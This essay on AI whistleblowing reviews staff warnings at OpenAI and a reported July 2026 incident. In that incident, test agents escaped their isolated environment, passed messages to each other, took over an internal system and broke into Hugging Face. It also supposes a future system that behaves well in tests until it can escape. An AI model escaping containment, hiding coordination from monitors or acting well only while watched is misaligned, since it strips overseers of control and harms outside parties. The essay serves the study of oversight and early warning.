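In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Leopold Aschenbrenner said that he had written a memo at OpenAI in 2023 warning of possible theft by foreign governments. He considered the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop them from stealing its models' weights or research secrets. He shared the memo with colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to members of the board, who then pressed executives about security.

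Aschenbrenner said that executives were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and that the company gave him a formal warning for it. He claims that his security concerns also led to his later dismissal, but OpenAI has denied this.

If his account is right, the memo reached people with power over the chief executive, and at least some of them took it seriously. It is unclear whether the memo made OpenAI safer. The company later tightened security, but it had other reasons to, including DeepSeek's alleged copying of its models. Colleagues who heard his story could conclude that writing to the board is effective but could get them fired.

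### Warnings before the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures in response.

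The New York Times reporters saw the messages themselves, so this is better evidence than a recollection. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. The employees may not have predicted a break-in at another company, but the weakness they described turned out to matter. In its report on the incident, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its new monitoring as effective, but the estimate also supports the employees' complaint.

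There were later signs too, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes from the same report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue |
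| July 5–7 | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system, repaired it, and the tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done |

The on-call staff knew about the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that in early July its existence was still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed the agents in May reported it to anyone, or whether anyone objected to continuing the test in June. Nothing published so far suggests that these people kept quiet because they thought their colleagues disagreed with them. They may have considered what they saw odd behavior by a model rather than an emergency.

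Nobody seems to have noticed other signs at the time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the agents had used two stolen Hugging Face accounts to probe the site as early as May 13. He said OpenAI had failed to detect this. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what its report described.

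The outside investigation could not determine what staff had known. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13, a period that OpenAI had chosen. The employees' emails and the observations in May and June all came earlier. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, but much less is public about what their staff knew beforehand.

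### When insiders disagree or raise false alarms

Employees with the same access can reach different conclusions. The anonymous sources who described unreleased models to Mills in November 2026 disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problems. An outsider who hears from one alarmed employee therefore needs to know how many others share the alarm.

Silence makes it harder for insiders to give early warning. Suppose 20 insiders judge a model independently. Each has a 50% chance of being worried if the model is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. If everyone who is worried speaks, an outsider hears from about 10 people when the model is dangerous and 4 when it is safe, which is a useful difference. If only one in five of the worried speak, the averages fall to 2 and 0.8. Hearing from exactly one person would then be slightly more likely if the model were safe (37%) than if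 it were dangerous (27%), so a single warning should reassure the outsider a little.

Disagreement matters less when a warning is about something people can check. The two OpenAI employees warned that tests lacked monitoring. An executive could have checked whether that was true even if the employees' colleagues disagreed about the chance of human extinction.

Independent judgment also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 employees has a 1% chance of raising the alarm about a harmless model in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. After enough false alarms, managers may stop listening. Simmons and Sutter found in a 2009 study of US tornado warnings that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms.

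A high rate of false alarms can still be worth accepting. If stopping a test costs $1 million and a missed break-in costs $500 million, stopping is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 500 is real. But it is hard to keep people checking carefully after hundreds of false alarms. OpenAI now tries to rely less on their judgment. Under its new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On June 27, before these rules, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

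### Famous cases and fast failures

Past cases may give too hopeful a picture of whistleblowing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers since 1970. They acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports had some effect, and that it overrepresents well-known cases. People who reported a danger without effect rarely appear on such lists, and neither do people who never reported it.

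Even these successful whistleblowers often had years to report the wrongdoing. In 80% of the cases it was ongoing rather than a single event, and where its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it. That is fast enough for a long-running fraud, but an AI system could cause damage much faster.

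OpenAI's agents carried out much of their attack on Hugging Face within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites people familiar with the incident, who said that even a talented human hacker would typically need a couple of weeks for such an attack. No employee could have written to the board, waited for a reply and stopped the attack within 13 hours. OpenAI only learned of the breach about a week afterward, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

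About six weeks passed between the internal team's observation in late May and the start of the July intrusion, and the two employees had also complained about monitoring before the incident. Insiders had time to warn about the conditions that made a fast failure possible, even though they had almost no time once it began. A future system might give no such signs, for instance if it behaved well in every test until it had a chance to escape. Staff could still report a missing safeguard, but they would have no misbehavior to point to when an executive said the release could not wait.
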